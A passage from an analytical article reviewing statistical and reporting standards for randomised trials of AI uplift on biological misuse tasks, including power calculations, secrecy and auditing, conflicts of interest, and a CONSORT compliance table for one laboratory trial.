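| Cell culture, as observed (55.3% and 68.8%) | about 215 | about 375 | about 420 |
| A doubling from 6.6% | about 350 | about 600 | about 675 |

The guidelines advise researchers without earlier results to plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. With a one-sided threshold of 0.005 and 90% power, that requires between 186 and 331 people per arm. The guidelines add that testing whether the effect differs between two groups, such as skilled and unskilled AI users, requires about four times as many people. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, half had 110 participants or fewer in total, and only three had more than 1,000.

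Most teams can't afford to recruit that many people, so in practice a stricter threshold would often mean lower power. Suppose there are 100 trials with 153 people each, and AI has the effect the laboratory team planned for in 20 of them and no effect in the other 80.

| One-sided threshold | Real effects detected | Real effects missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 18 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.005 | 13 | 7 | 0.4 |

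The stricter threshold prevents three or four false alarms but misses five more real effects. That is a good trade-off when a company claims that its product makes people better at their jobs, but a bad one when researchers are looking for signs of misuse. OpenAI pointed out about its own study that a missed effect may be much worse than a false alarm.

The guidelines soften the threshold by advising researchers to treat P values as a scale and describe evidence as suggestive, strong or very strong. This advice is better than the threshold, because nobody would have to argue about whether a result such as the one for cell culture met it.

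### A framework nobody has tested

The framework has not gone through systematic community review or a pilot, and nobody has measured whether following it improves research. The guidelines acknowledge this and call for expert review and pilot testing before anyone uses the AI-specific parts, or the whole combination, to design studies or inform policy. That advice is in tension with the rest of the paper, which offers the framework to researchers as a planning aid and to funders and policymakers as a way to assess studies.

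The lack of testing matters less for random assignment, blinded assessment and pre-registration, because they have a long record in other fields. It matters more for the threshold of 0.005 and the advice on AI skill, which have much less support in this field.

The paper also argues against adopting only part of the framework, because strength in one area can't make up for a gap in another. A large sample, for example, can't fix a bad outcome measure. But 33 demanding guidelines may put off small teams, and some take far fewer resources than others. A team can report how long participants had, how many dropped out and what its "±" means in a few sentences. It makes sense to require those things now and keep the more demanding guidelines as goals.

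### Deciding what to keep secret

Some details of a misuse study are dangerous to publish. The chat transcripts might show which questions produced useful answers, and a list of the points where novices got stuck could show an attacker which problems to solve first. Even the main result can be sensitive, because if one model greatly helps novices, malicious people learn which model to use. A company can reduce that last problem by adding safeguards before it publishes.

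Most of what readers need to judge a trial would not help an attacker. This includes how many people took part, how long they had, how they were assigned, how many dropped out of each arm and how uncertain the result is. A company that cites security as a reason for leaving these details out should have to explain why.

Commercial secrecy is harder to defend on safety grounds, although companies have understandable reasons not to describe unreleased models. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested that outside teams secure the right to publish in their contracts, but a team that needs special access to a model without its safety filters is not in a strong position to negotiate.

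Unpublished trials can also bias the overall estimate of uplift. Suppose 13 published trials find an average uplift of 5 percentage points and three unpublished ones find an average of 30. The average across all 16 is 9.7 points, nearly twice the published figure. If the unpublished trials found no uplift, the published average would instead be too high. Outsiders can't tell which is the case, and may not know that the unpublished trials exist. A public registry entry giving only a trial's date, its size and who holds the full protocol would at least let them see that a result was missing.

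Some of the interviewed researchers favoured tiered access, in which the public gets enough information to interpret the result and approved researchers get the sensitive details. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that companies give whatever they leave out of their public reports to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. They also give credit to companies that tell such a body in advance which results would change their conclusion, so that nobody can change the criteria later.

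This kind of audit fits badly into the four levels of openness because the first three are cumulative. A study whose data can't be made public never completes the second level, however thoroughly an auditor has checked it. For misuse studies, it would be better to treat private verification as an alternative to public sharing.

The auditor should be able to see the individual results, rerun the analysis and compare it with the original plan. The auditor's published statement should list what was checked, and the company should not be able to edit it. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, as a warning of what can happen without outside scrutiny. A good audit can confirm that a company reported its trial accurately, but it can't correct weaknesses in the trial itself, such as having only nine participants.

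Independent auditors may also be hard to find. One interviewee called the world of AI uplift research "still kind of small", and the same names appear on much of the work. Shen Zhou Hong, a lead author of the laboratory trial, is also an author of the interview study, and Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, is the corresponding author of STREAM. Their experience makes the standards more practical, but someone else should check whether their trials comply. Trial specialists from medicine or economics could do much of this checking, with help from a biologist.

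### Checking the laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues had an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, which assessed the risks of publishing and authorised publication. Such a board protects against releasing dangerous information, but it doesn't replace an audit, which checks whether the paper is correct.

Two of the trial's funders, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, each had a representative on that board. The authors also thank staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose models the trial tested, for help with its design and operations. They declare no competing interests and state that the funders had no authority over the trial's design or execution.

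AI companies benefit from a finding of little uplift, so readers should know about these connections. Under the guidelines, researchers should explicitly flag any support from companies whose products they evaluate. The paper discloses the connections, but someone who read only the competing interests statement would miss them. The registration, blinding and public code made it much harder for sponsors to influence the result, but could not prevent them from influencing the choice of tasks.

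The trial reports its methods more openly than its data. Readers can recompute the main P values from the published counts, but they would need each participant's results to rerun the analyses of progress, time to success and pooled effects. The data availability statement links only to the registration and the analysis plan.

The authors state that the trial satisfies CONSORT 2025. The table compares the trial with the main items in CONSORT and the newer guidelines. The newer guidelines came out three months after the trial's results, so the team could not have followed them.

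| Reporting item | What the trial reports | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Design named in the title and abstract | The abstract describes a randomised controlled trial, but the title does not | Partly met |
| Registration | The team registered the trial before participants started, and a fuller analysis plan before unblinding | Met |
| Changes to the plan | The paper gives the changed success criteria and statistical test, with reasons | Met |
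| Baseline data collected before assignment | The team checked eligibility first, but ran its baseline surveys in the fifth session | Partly met |
| Random assignment | An independent statistician used a public program and public random numbers | Met |
| Participant flow | A diagram follows the 153 people through assignment, dropout and analysis | Met |
| Blinding | The paper states which staff knew the arms and why participants had to | Met |
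| AI system | The paper names the model series, the dates of new releases and the lack of safety classifiers | Met |
| Estimand | The plan defines the effect for each outcome and how to treat dropout | Met |
| Sample size | The paper gives the expected success rates and admits they were too high | Met |
| Estimates with intervals and exact P values | The paper gives both for the main outcomes | Met |
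| Threshold of 0.005 for new claims | The team used a one-sided threshold of 0.05 | Not met |
| Claims that match the evidence | The paper discusses its limits at length, but overstates the cell culture result | Partly met |
| Data and code | The code is public, but the data statement lists no participant-level dataset | Partly met |
| Funding and interests | The paper names its funders and the companies that helped, but not as competing interests | Partly met |
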